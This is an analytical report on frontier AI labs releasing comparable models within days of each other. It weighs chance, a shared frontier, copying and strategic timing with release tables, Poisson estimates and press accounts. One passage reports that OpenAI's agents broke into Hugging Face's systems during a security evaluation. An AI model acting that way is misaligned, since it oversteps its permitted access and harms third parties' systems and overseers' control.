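# What near-simultaneous frontier AI releases reveal about lead times and racing

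## What a release cluster is and what could cause one

A release cluster is a group of comparable models that different companies release within a few days of each other. On 5 February 2026, for example, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, respectively, within minutes of each other (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). The clusters that attract the most attention involve frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available when they appear. Only a handful of companies build them.

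People who study AI policy care about release clusters because they look like evidence of a race. When rivals release models on the same day, it may mean that no company is far ahead and that each is hurrying to keep up with the others, though either inference could be wrong.

How close two launches must be to count as a cluster is a matter of convention. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) that GPT-5.5 came one week after Anthropic's latest model. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, Forlini (2026) reported the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas (2026) dated the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to November 17, about eight days later. A window wide enough to include these pairs produces more clusters and makes each one less surprising.

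### Three dates behind one launch

Before a company launches a model, it has usually developed the capability and finished testing, but outsiders rarely learn the date of either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful exception because the company wrote about the model for a month before anyone could use it.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. That date is slightly imprecise because, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers and developers to follow "in the coming days".

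Astra's capabilities predate its release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) describes a post from the start of August in which OpenAI published Astra's proofs for ten long-standing mathematical problems. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for judging dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance.

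Testing and work on safeguards filled most of August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, judged the safeguards good enough for release, and acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson explained to Fortune (2026) that the company had paused everything after its agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and had then taken extra time over safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the start of September that Astra's training had been complete for some time, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic发新模型，OpenAI同日预告新品将安全优先* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

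According to the same report, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The launches were two days apart, but that gap doesn't measure the difference in capability, because OpenAI had held Astra for at least a month, much of that time for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's schedule.

Deployment lag is the time between having a capability internally and releasing it, and it varies a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview dates the first internal use of an early version to 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the card on 7 April. For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later.

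Developers sometimes build a model and never release it. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short of the company's safety bar (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). A count of launches would miss that model.

### Lead, reign and catch-up time

A hypothetical example helps distinguish three more terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose lab A first has a model with a given capability on 1 January and releases it on 1 April. Lab B reaches the same capability on 1 March and releases its model on 2 April. Lab C reaches it on 1 September.

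A *lead* is how many months of progress separate the most capable lab from its nearest rival, counting unreleased models. On 1 March lab A's lead is about two months, because B has only just reached the point that A passed on 1 January. *Catch-up time* is how long a given rival takes to reach a level the leader has already reached, so each rival has its own: two months for B, eight for C. The deployment lag is 90 days for A and 32 for B. A *reign* is how long one released model holds the top place on some measure of capability. If B's model scores slightly higher than A's, A's model reigns for a single day. (Real reigns are longer. Epoch AI puts the median at about seven weeks for the models that have led since GPT-4.)

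A one-day reign can therefore go with a two-month lead. The gap between the two releases is B's catch-up time, plus B's deployment lag, minus A's deployment lag:

$$59 + 32 - 90 = 1 \text{ day}$$

An outsider sees only the one-day gap between the releases. The gap would be the same if B caught up in one day and both labs had equal release lags, or if B took six months to catch up and A held back its model for long enough. B could even have been ahead all along and spent longer on testing.

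### A scale for comparing models

To call two models comparable, or one of them the best, one needs a common scale, and the one that appears most often in what follows is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single capability score. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, wear out in one to three years as models come close to full marks. In the scores that Epoch AI lists, GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 later got 87% on the competition set and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The ECI joins such tests into one scale by way of the models that have taken several of them. The technique, Epoch AI explains, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. The formula is

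$$s_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $s_{m,b}$ is model *m*'s expected score on benchmark *b*, as a fraction of full marks. $C_m$ is the model's capability, or ECI, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply its scores rise with capability. The expected score always lies between 0 and 1, and is one half when capability equals difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistics in full. ECI units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

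Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February, have almost the same ECI, at 155.55 and 155.85. The top score rose by about 11.3 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and at that pace a 0.3-point difference equals about a week of progress. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score is more than ten points wide, so it isn't safe to conclude that GPT-5.3 Codex was better.

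The index mostly covers models that companies have released, so it measures reigns much better than leads. Anthropic has its own internal fork of the index, which the changelog of the Mythos Preview system card distinguishes from the public leaderboard. A single number also cannot show whether two models are good at the same things, which would matter to anyone who suspected copying.

### Four explanations

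The simplest explanation is chance. Labs release models often. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn took the top place on the ECI, and many more were released without reaching it. With so many releases, some will fall close together by coincidence. Chance could explain the dates, but not why the models released on them are nearly equal, since random dates could as easily pair a strong model with a weak one.

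A shared frontier would explain why the models are similarly capable, since labs draw on the same chips, published ideas and people. When a new generation of chips goes on sale, or somebody publishes a better training method, every well-funded lab can use it, and several reach a similar level at a similar time without watching one another. This does not easily explain releases minutes apart. Training runs and safety tests take different lengths of time at different companies, and a common supply of chips would not lead them to release on the same Thursday in February.

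Copying is a more direct link, in which one lab draws on another's work instead of on a common pool. The clearest form is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A looser form is seeing a rival's product work and then building the same thing. The line between copying and using shared knowledge is fuzzy, since a published idea is common property, while a method that leaks through a departing employee is somewhere in between. The follower has to get hold of the original, study it and train a model, so copying is a natural explanation for a release some months after a rival's but a poor one for a release on the same day, unless the follower had learned about the work well before its release.

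Under strategic timing, companies move release dates in response to rivals. A company may preempt a rival by launching early to win attention or customers first. It may hold a finished model and release it when a rival launches, to draw attention away from the rival. It may also avoid the date of a rival's big announcement, which would make clusters rarer. These moves all require a model that is ready to release, since a lab whose next model is still in testing cannot answer a launch within hours. The deployment lag therefore sets how far a company can shift its release date. The Astra case shows that this can be weeks, but it does not show that OpenAI timed the release against a rival, because the company's stated reasons for waiting were about safety.

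These explanations do not exclude one another. On its face, the likeliest combination is that shared inputs bring labs within weeks of each other and the labs then choose the exact day for strategic reasons. In the invented example, common chips and ideas might be why B needed two months to match A rather than two years. B might have launched on 2 April rather than at the end of the month because its marketing department had heard about A's plans. An email proving that B picked its date to follow A would not explain the two months, and proof that both labs trained on the same chips would not explain why the launches were one day apart.

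What separates the explanations is the pattern each would leave behind.

| Explanation | Spacing of release dates | Similarity of the models | Order of arrival | When one lab stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Same-day pairs turn up only as often as the number of launches would produce by accident | No closer than any two models from the same few months | Random | Rivals keep to their own dates |
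| Shared frontier | Weeks apart, seldom hours | Close in overall capability, often with similar methods | Changes from one round to the next | Rivals reach the same level at about the time they would have anyway |
| Copying | A delay every time, long enough to study the original and train | Close, sometimes down to shared quirks and errors, with the copy a little weaker | The same lab first each time | If the leader stops, followers slow down once they have caught up; if a follower stops, the leader carries on |
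| Strategic timing | More same-day pairs than accident allows, or odd gaps around a rival's launch | Loose, since a company launches whatever it has ready | Whoever moves to preempt comes first, whoever responds comes second, often by hours | Rivals' release dates move, while the dates on which they gain a capability need not |

The order of releases can be hard to establish. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, described an Anthropic launch with an OpenAI reply, while 吕 (2026), in *最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型*, had OpenAI going first and Anthropic following about an hour and a half later. That is hardly enough time to prepare a launch from scratch, so if either company was responding, it was probably responding to something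 it had heard beforehand. The order on the day is therefore weak evidence of which company set the pace.

That pair also shows why it is important to check what the companies launched. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *What AI slowdown?* that these were cheaper versions of flagship models, not a major step up in capability. The releases still count as a cluster, and a price war is a plausible motive for one, but they reveal little about who leads at the frontier.

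The last column matters most for policy but is the hardest to observe, because leading labs seldom pause. If labs share a frontier, a lab that pauses alone delays a new capability by at most its lead, because its rivals reach the capability without its help. If rivals mostly copy the leader, its pause slows them too. If labs timed their releases strategically, the release dates are a poor guide to the lead, and so to how long a pause could delay a new capability.

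## How often releases would coincide by chance

If companies chose release dates without regard to one another, some releases would still fall close together, for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday. The 23 people make 253 pairs, and each pair is another chance of a match. So clusters of releases prove little unless there are more of them than chance would produce with that number of launches.

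### Which releases count

How often releases would coincide by chance depends heavily on what counts as a release. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a software company's running record of new frontier models, grew from 100 models in late August 2026 to 121 on 8 October, or one new model every two days. With so many models counted, almost every launch falls close to another.

A stricter rule, based on the definition of a frontier model, counts a release only if its ECI is within five points of the best score that any company's released model had by the end of that day. Models that one company releases on the same day count as one release. Five points is about four months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year.

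Between 5 August 2025 and 9 June 2026, 20 releases in Epoch AI's table pass. (Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so these scores, from September 2026, differ slightly from the June scores for the February pair.)

| Date | Company | Model | ECI | Points behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 5 Aug 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 144.44 | 3.07 |
| Thu 7 Aug | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 0 |
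| Mon 29 Sep | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.93 | 3.07 |
| Tue 7 Oct | OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0 |
| Thu 6 Nov | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.11 | 4.18 |
| Thu 13 Nov | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 149.63 | 0.66 |
| Tue 18 Nov | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.06 | 0 |
| Mon 24 Nov | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.97 | 3.09 |
| Thu 11 Dec | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 0 |
| Wed 17 Dec | Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 151.73 | 3.34 |
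| Thu 5 Feb 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 154.98 | 1.24 |
| Thu 5 Feb | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 0 |
| Tue 17 Feb | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.16 | 4.06 |
| Tue 17 Feb | xAI | Grok 4.20 | 152.09 | 4.13 |
| Thu 19 Feb | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.61 | 1.61 |
| Thu 5 Mar | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 0 |
| Thu 16 Apr | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.93 | 2.62 |
| Thu 23 Apr | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 0 |
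| Thu 28 May | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.73 | 3.98 |
| Tue 9 Jun | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 0 |

Anthropic has eight releases, OpenAI seven, Google three, and xAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot one each. xAI also released Grok 4.3 Beta on 17 April, a day after Claude Opus 4.7, but Grok was more than nine points behind the best model, so the two models weren't comparable.

### The calculation

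Twenty releases make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. A cluster needs releases from different companies, so excluding the 28 Anthropic pairs, 21 OpenAI pairs and 3 Google pairs leaves 138.

Now suppose that each release falls on a random day among the 309 in the period. Any given pair lands on the same day with probability 1/309, so the expected number of same-day pairs is

$$\lambda = \frac{138}{309} \approx 0.45$$

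When many pairs each have a small chance of matching, the Poisson distribution gives a good approximation to the number of matches. The chance of no match is $e^{-\lambda}$, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of at least one. The table has two same-day pairs, on 5 and 17 February. The chance of two or more is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda) \approx 7.4\%$$

A two-day window works in the same way. Once the first release of a pair has a date, five days are close enough: that day, the two before it and the two after. The probability is therefore about 5/309, or slightly less because of the ends of the period, and the expected number of pairs is 2.2. The table has five: one on 5 and 7 August, one on 5 February, and three among the releases of 17 and 19 February. Five or more would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time. (Pairs that share a release aren't fully independent, but the correction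 is small.)

There were about twice as many close pairs as chance would produce on average, but a surplus that large isn't very rare, since random dates would produce one 7.5% of the time. The 7.5% isn't the probability that the dates were random, which would also depend on how plausible the other explanations are.

### Working days

None of these 20 models came out on a weekend. Spreading the releases at random over only the period's 221 weekdays raises the expected number of same-day pairs to 0.62 and the chance of at least one to 46%. The expected number of pairs released within two days of each other rises to 2.4, and the chance of five or more to 9%.

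Releases also cluster on certain weekdays, with 11 of the 20 falling on a Thursday and six on a Tuesday. If each release keeps its weekday and only the week is random, the expected number of same-day pairs rises to 1.1, two and a half times the first figure. The chance of two or more same-day pairs is then 30%, and the chance of five or more pairs within two days is 14%. A shared preference for Thursdays is enough to make same-day launches fairly common.

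Seasonal gaps also make coincidences more likely. None of the 20 releases came between 18 December and 4 February, presumably in part because of the holidays. Leaving those seven weeks out of the all-days calculation raises the expected number of pairs within two days from 2.2 to 2.6, and the chance of five or more pairs to 13%. Developer conferences could have a similar effect if several companies plan launches around them.

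### One model can change the result

xAI's Grok 4.1 isn't in the table because Epoch AI doesn't list it. Epoch AI scores a model only when it has at least four benchmark results, so a launch can be missing for reasons unrelated to its importance. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* dates Grok 4.1 to 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro. Adding it makes six pairs and cuts the chance from 7.5% to 4%, which is below the 5% line that researchers conventionally use for statistical significance. Dropping Grok 4.20 instead leaves three pairs, and the chance jumps to 30%.

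| Version of the count | Cross-company pairs | Expected within two days | Found | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 releases, any day | 138 | 2.2 | 5 | 7.5% |
| Weekdays only | 138 | 2.4 | 5 | 9% |
| Each release keeps its weekday | 138 | 2.7 | 5 | 14% |
| Add Grok 4.1 | 157 | 2.5 | 6 | 4% |
| Drop Grok 4.20 | 119 | 1.9 | 3 | 30% |
| Start on 6 August instead of 5 August | 126 | 2.0 | 4 | 15% |
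| Cut-off of four points | 91 | 1.5 | 2 | 43% |
| Cut-off of six points | 200 | 3.2 | 6 | 11% |
| Extend to 13 August 2026 | 164 | 2.2 | 5 | 7% |

The cut-off affects the result as much as the choice of models does. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out on the same day as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and missed the five-point limit by 0.01 points. Had it qualified, there would have been three same-day pairs, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1.5%. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Grok 4.20 alone is nearly five points wide, so a difference of 0.01 points is not meaningful. Meta's Muse Spark is six points behind in the September scores but would have qualified on Epoch AI's June scores.

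### The rest of 2026

Epoch AI's table runs to 13 August 2026. Only two releases between June and that date qualify, GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and neither adds a pair.

The autumn releases have dates but no ECI scores, so the best available rule is a cruder one that counts releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but leaves out each company's smallest models. The September dates come from DemandSphere. For November, Anthropic dated its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 to the 9th, and Rojas dated GPT-6.2 to the 17th. On Google's blog, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that model on the 10th, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed on the 18th.

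| Dates in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (1st) | GPT-6 Astra (3rd) | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2nd) |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | none |
| 28–30 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (28th) | GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | Gemini 4 Argon (30th) |
| 9–10 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th) | none | Gemini 4 Carbon (10th) |
| 17–18 November | none | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17th) | Gemini 4 Neon (18th) |

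Every release in this table has a neighbour, which looks like much stronger evidence than the earlier count. The table omits one release, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) places it between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 but gives no date.

Some of the dates are also debatable because the models were released in stages. Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October and opened it to subscribers and developers two weeks later (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). GPT-6 Astra went to a limited group on 3 September, and DemandSphere gives 8 September for general availability.

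The choice of release date matters most for the companies' seven best models: the two Fables, the two Astras, Argon, Carbon and Neon. Whether we date them all by first limited release or all by general availability, two pairs came out within two days of each other. The chance of two or more such pairs over the 87 days from 26 August to 20 November is about 23%. Using limited release dates excludes the November pair of Fable 5.2 and Carbon, while using general availability excludes the September pair of Fable 5.1 and Astra. Counting both gives three pairs, which has about a 6% chance, but that requires dating Astra by limited release and Carbon by general availability.

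The evidence looks stronger with all 12 releases. Even if Carbon's date is late October, there are eight pairs, compared with 2.7 expected by chance, and chance would produce eight or more only about 1% of the time. That rises to a few per cent if each release keeps its weekday. This is the best date evidence against pure chance, but the list has no capability scores and the period drew attention because it was busy. Much of the evidence also comes from cheaper models like those of 22 September, which may reflect a price war.

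### What dates leave out

Release dates omit the time of day, which is a serious loss for 5 February, when the launches were minutes apart. Release times aren't random either. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, wrote just before noon Pacific time that Anthropic had announced the models less than an hour earlier. Google posted the Carbon announcement at 8 a.m. and the Neon one at 1 p.m., and Newsroom America published *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) at 9:45 a.m.

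If companies launch at random moments within that five-hour stretch, two same-day launches fall within 15 minutes of each other about 10% of the time, compared with 2% if they could launch at any hour. Given the 10% figure and the expected number of same-day pairs on weekdays, the chance of at least one pair this close in the ten months is roughly 6% to 10%, or 2% to 4% for launches within five minutes. So the February coincidence is unusual but far from impossible.

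Time zones can also change a release's reported date. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, published in Beijing on 18 November, reported that the model had arrived early that morning, while American outlets dated the release to the 17th.

A more basic problem is the small number of events. Suppose companies did respond to one another, and this doubled the expected number of close pairs over the ten months from 2.2 to 4.4. Significance at the 5% level would require at least six pairs, which would occur only 29% of the time even at the doubled rate. At the same pace of releases, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require roughly three and a half years of data. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that companies ignore one another.

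People also tend to define clusters after noticing them. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, grouped Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3, which came out between 8 and 16 July. The threshold was a score above 50 on the firm's own index, where Claude Fable 5 led with 60. Of the four, only GPT-5.6 was within five points of the best model on the ECI.

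Adding the other three to the count up to 13 August makes eight pairs and drops the chance from 7% to 1.4%. But that calculation is biased, because it uses a looser standard for including models from a famous week than for models from quiet ones. Choosing a two-day window after looking at the dates is a milder version of the same mistake, and so is starting the period on the day of a release that belongs to a cluster.

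### A better test

A more direct approach would ask whether one company's launch makes another's more likely in the days that follow. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For company *i* on day *t*, a simple model is

$$h_i(t) = b_i(t)\, e^{\beta R_i(t)}$$

where $b_i(t)$ is the company's ordinary rate of launching. It can depend on the weekday, the season and the time since the company's last release. $R_i(t)$ is 1 if a rival launched in the previous two days and 0 otherwise. If $\beta$ is zero, rivals' launches make no difference. If $e^{\beta}$ is 3, a launch is three times as likely just after a rival's.

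A crude test is possible with the 20 releases. Of the 309 days, 14 came one or two days after an Anthropic launch. OpenAI launched once on those days, with GPT-5 on 7 August, and six times on the other 295, so its daily rate was about 3.5 times higher just after an Anthropic launch. If OpenAI's seven launches were timed at random, there would be a 28% chance of at least one falling on those 14 days, so the higher rate could be chance. Anthropic never launched one or two days after OpenAI. Neither count includes the 5 February pair, because the dates don't show which company launched first that day.

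More data would help separate strategic timing from a shared frontier. A sharp rise in releases for two or three days after a rival's launch would suggest strategic timing, since no lab can train a model that quickly, while a rise lasting weeks would fit a shared frontier better. Shifting each company's whole calendar by a random number of weeks and recounting the coincidences would help estimate how many occur by chance, while preserving each company's release rhythm and preferred weekdays.

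Preemption would still be hard to detect. If a company launched the day before a rival to preempt it, the model would count the rival's launch as the response because it came second. To correct for that, researchers would need to know when each company had planned to launch and when it learned of the other's plans.

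## What companies and reporters say about release timing

Explaining why a company launched on a particular day requires knowing what date it had planned and what it had heard about its rivals. Companies rarely publish either. Reporters have learned some of this from unnamed employees, and executives sometimes answer questions about it, usually on launch day, when they are promoting the product.

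### ChatGPT, November 2022

The best account of a company speeding up a launch because of a rival is about ChatGPT. In a Reuters investigation that BNN Bloomberg ran as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), four people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told staff to speed up a competing product. ChatGPT came out two weeks later, on 30 November.

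In the full text that Daily Sabah printed, the sources also described an earlier idea to launch a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. One person remembered the change of plan as "we got to ship this in two weeks". GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so waiting for it would have delayed ChatGPT by 104 days. That is an upper estimate of how much the change of plan sped up the launch, since officials had only "considered" the March date.

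These are anonymous recollections from three and a half years later, but Kevin Roose reported much the same thing in the New York Times in February 2023. His sources said OpenAI also wanted feedback from an early release that it could use to improve GPT-4.

OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT, a chat interface for a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. GPT-4, its new frontier model, had finished training in August 2022, but OpenAI kept testing it until March 2023. So the rumour about Anthropic brought ChatGPT's release forward by up to three and a half months but apparently didn't change GPT-4's schedule.

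The rumour was also a poor guide to Anthropic's plans. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and later said it had held the model back to do safety research. It launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4, more than three months after OpenAI had hurried out ChatGPT to beat it. Without ChatGPT's success, Anthropic might have launched even later.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

In March 2024 Google announced that its annual developer conference, Google I/O, would open on 14 May. On 10 May OpenAI announced a livestream for 13 May, where it presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Google showed its own conversational assistant, Project Astra, the next day.

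OpenAI had two months' notice of the date of Google's event and scheduled its own demonstration for the day before. A company that launches several products a year will sometimes land next to a rival's event by accident, but this was the largest fixed date in its main rival's year, and both companies demonstrated the same kind of product. The timing was probably deliberate, though without an insider's account this is an inference.

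OpenAI did not need to rush GPT-4o. In the week before the launch, an unnamed chatbot had appeared on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and OpenAI confirmed on launch day that it was a version of GPT-4o. The voice feature was less ready, reaching a small group of paying users on 30 July, 11 weeks after the demonstration, and most subscribers in late September. A company can therefore draw press coverage away from a rival by demonstrating a feature and delivering it later, and a count of launch dates will include the demonstration as a release.

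### Gemini 3, "code red" and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. At the start of December, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and delayed several other projects to put more people and computing power into ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and about four weeks after GPT-5.1.

Reporters asked Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, whether the code red had caused the release. She said it had helped, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months: "We don't turn around these models in just a week."

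Her claim about the model is well supported. OpenAI executives said that outside testers, including the legal software company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, had had GPT-5.2 for "several weeks". Kahn pointed out that the model would therefore have been finished before the code red. Aidan Clark, who leads training research at OpenAI, said that the improvements included pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. It seems unlikely that OpenAI could have started pretraining after 18 November and had a finished model with customers by the end of the month.

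Her claim about the date is weaker. On 5 December The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned the release for later in December and brought it forward under pressure from Google, perhaps to the 9th. If so, the shift was at most about three weeks and probably less. Simo had good reasons to play it down. A rushed release would have looked bad on the day a lawsuit was filed linking ChatGPT to a murder-suicide, and admitting that Google had set the schedule would have reinforced the impression that OpenAI was falling behind. However, The Verge's sources were anonymous, and the plan for "later in December" may never have been firm. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI built the model on its own schedule and then picked an earlier day.

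The code red also delayed other launches. When a company responds to a rival's launch by moving staff and chips to one product, its other releases can become less frequent for a while.

### 5 February 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out within minutes of each other. WTOP (2026) reported that Anthropic announced first and OpenAI followed "shortly after". Some reporters treated the timing as deliberate. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI timed its announcement "to land at the exact same moment" as Anthropic's, but the brief cites no source for this and puts the release on a Wednesday, although 5 February was a Thursday. *OpenAI and Anthropic go to war* (2026), in the newsletter Latent Space, argues that anyone who saw sheer coincidence was underestimating how hard the companies compete. This argument from motive is probably sound, but it doesn't show what either company knew about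 the other's plans.

The two companies could also have chosen that Thursday independently, because the Super Bowl was on Sunday 8 February and both had bought advertising time in it. OpenAI advertised the Codex app, as the Oxford e-Research Centre noted, so it had a strong reason to release a new Codex model that week. Fortune (2026) described the "dueling releases" as part of a feud that had spilled over into the advertisements. The Super Bowl doesn't explain why the launches came minutes apart, but that might be chance, since companies often launch in the same part of the morning.

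Whichever explanation is right, OpenAI had its model well before that morning, and the most it could have decided that day was when to release it. The company wrote that its researchers had used early versions of GPT-5.3 Codex to improve the training of later ones, and had used Codex to find faults in the training run.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told Reuters that after each Anthropic release, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". His company benefits when people want to compare new models, so he has some interest in the rivalry. Among the frontier releases from August 2025 to July 2026 in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI tended to follow Anthropic quickly, but Anthropic didn't tend to follow OpenAI quickly. The median wait from an Anthropic release to OpenAI's next was 12 days, compared with about 24 if Anthropic's dates had fallen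 at random between OpenAI's. The median wait from an OpenAI release to Anthropic's next was about 39 days, compared with 25 for random dates. With eight cases each way, this is only suggestive. Six of OpenAI's eight waits were shorter than the random median, and chance alone would produce six or more 14% of the time.

### Summer to November 2026

Government review can also affect when a model launches. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information that Altman had told staff GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners, at a time when the US government wanted to review new models before their public release. The wider release followed on 9 July. Such a review can delay several companies' models at once or clear them one after another, and either would change the pattern of release dates without any company responding to a rival. OpenAI did have a rival in mind by launch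 day, however. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* mentions that the company's announcement highlighted benchmarks on which the largest version, Sol, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable.

The launches of 22 September were about price. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, 20% less than for Opus 5. Anthropic also said that typical work would cost about 40% less, because the model uses fewer tokens per task. According to Franzen, the new model outperformed Anthropic's more expensive flagships, which were three weeks old. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol and Luna even lower, at half its promotional rate for GPT-5.6.

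Both companies attributed their price cuts to efficiency. OpenAI credited "improvements in caching and inference", and Anthropic said it was passing its savings on to customers. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Nolan that the two were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit from AI. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would much rather hear that prices are falling because of lower costs than because of a price war. The companies therefore had reason to cite efficiency whether or not it was the real cause.

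Price is the part of a launch that a company can change most quickly. One report put an hour and a half between these two launches, which would have been enough time to cut a price, though no reporter has shown that either company did. Reporters tend to describe the second launch as a reply to the first. Riley used the verb "counters" for OpenAI, and Axios opened its April story on GPT-5.5 by counting the days since Anthropic's launch. Companies know that reporters will write about two close launches as a contest, which gives them a reason to launch close to a rival.

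A leak before November's launches suggests that a model can be ready weeks before its release. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), a Chinese report published early on 2 November Beijing time, described a user's billing record in which GPT-6.2 Astra already accounted for 19.8% of calls. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November. If the record was genuine, OpenAI was running the model on real work more than two weeks before the launch, and before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th or Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to the public on the 10th.

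The leak is not fully reliable. The same report called the coming Anthropic models Fable 5.5 and Mythos 5.5, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It also predicted that the competing launches would fall within a single week, but they came in pairs on 9–10 and 17–18 November. Google launched second in each pair, a day after Anthropic and then a day after OpenAI. This pattern would fit a strategy of responding to rivals' launches, but Google had already given Carbon to selected users in late October, and no one has reported that it moved either launch date.

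OpenAI also released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra, by 28 October, according to Willison's (2026) running log of AI news. Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI as saying that a name like 6.1 implies the model "isn't a giant enough leap to merit the headlines" of a 7. So OpenAI chooses how much publicity to seek for a release as well as when to seek it.

### Going first, answering and keeping clear

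Economists have studied release timing in other industries. A company with a finished product can gain by releasing it first, releasing it right after a rival's, or avoiding a rival's release date, and the best choice depends on how customers divide their attention.

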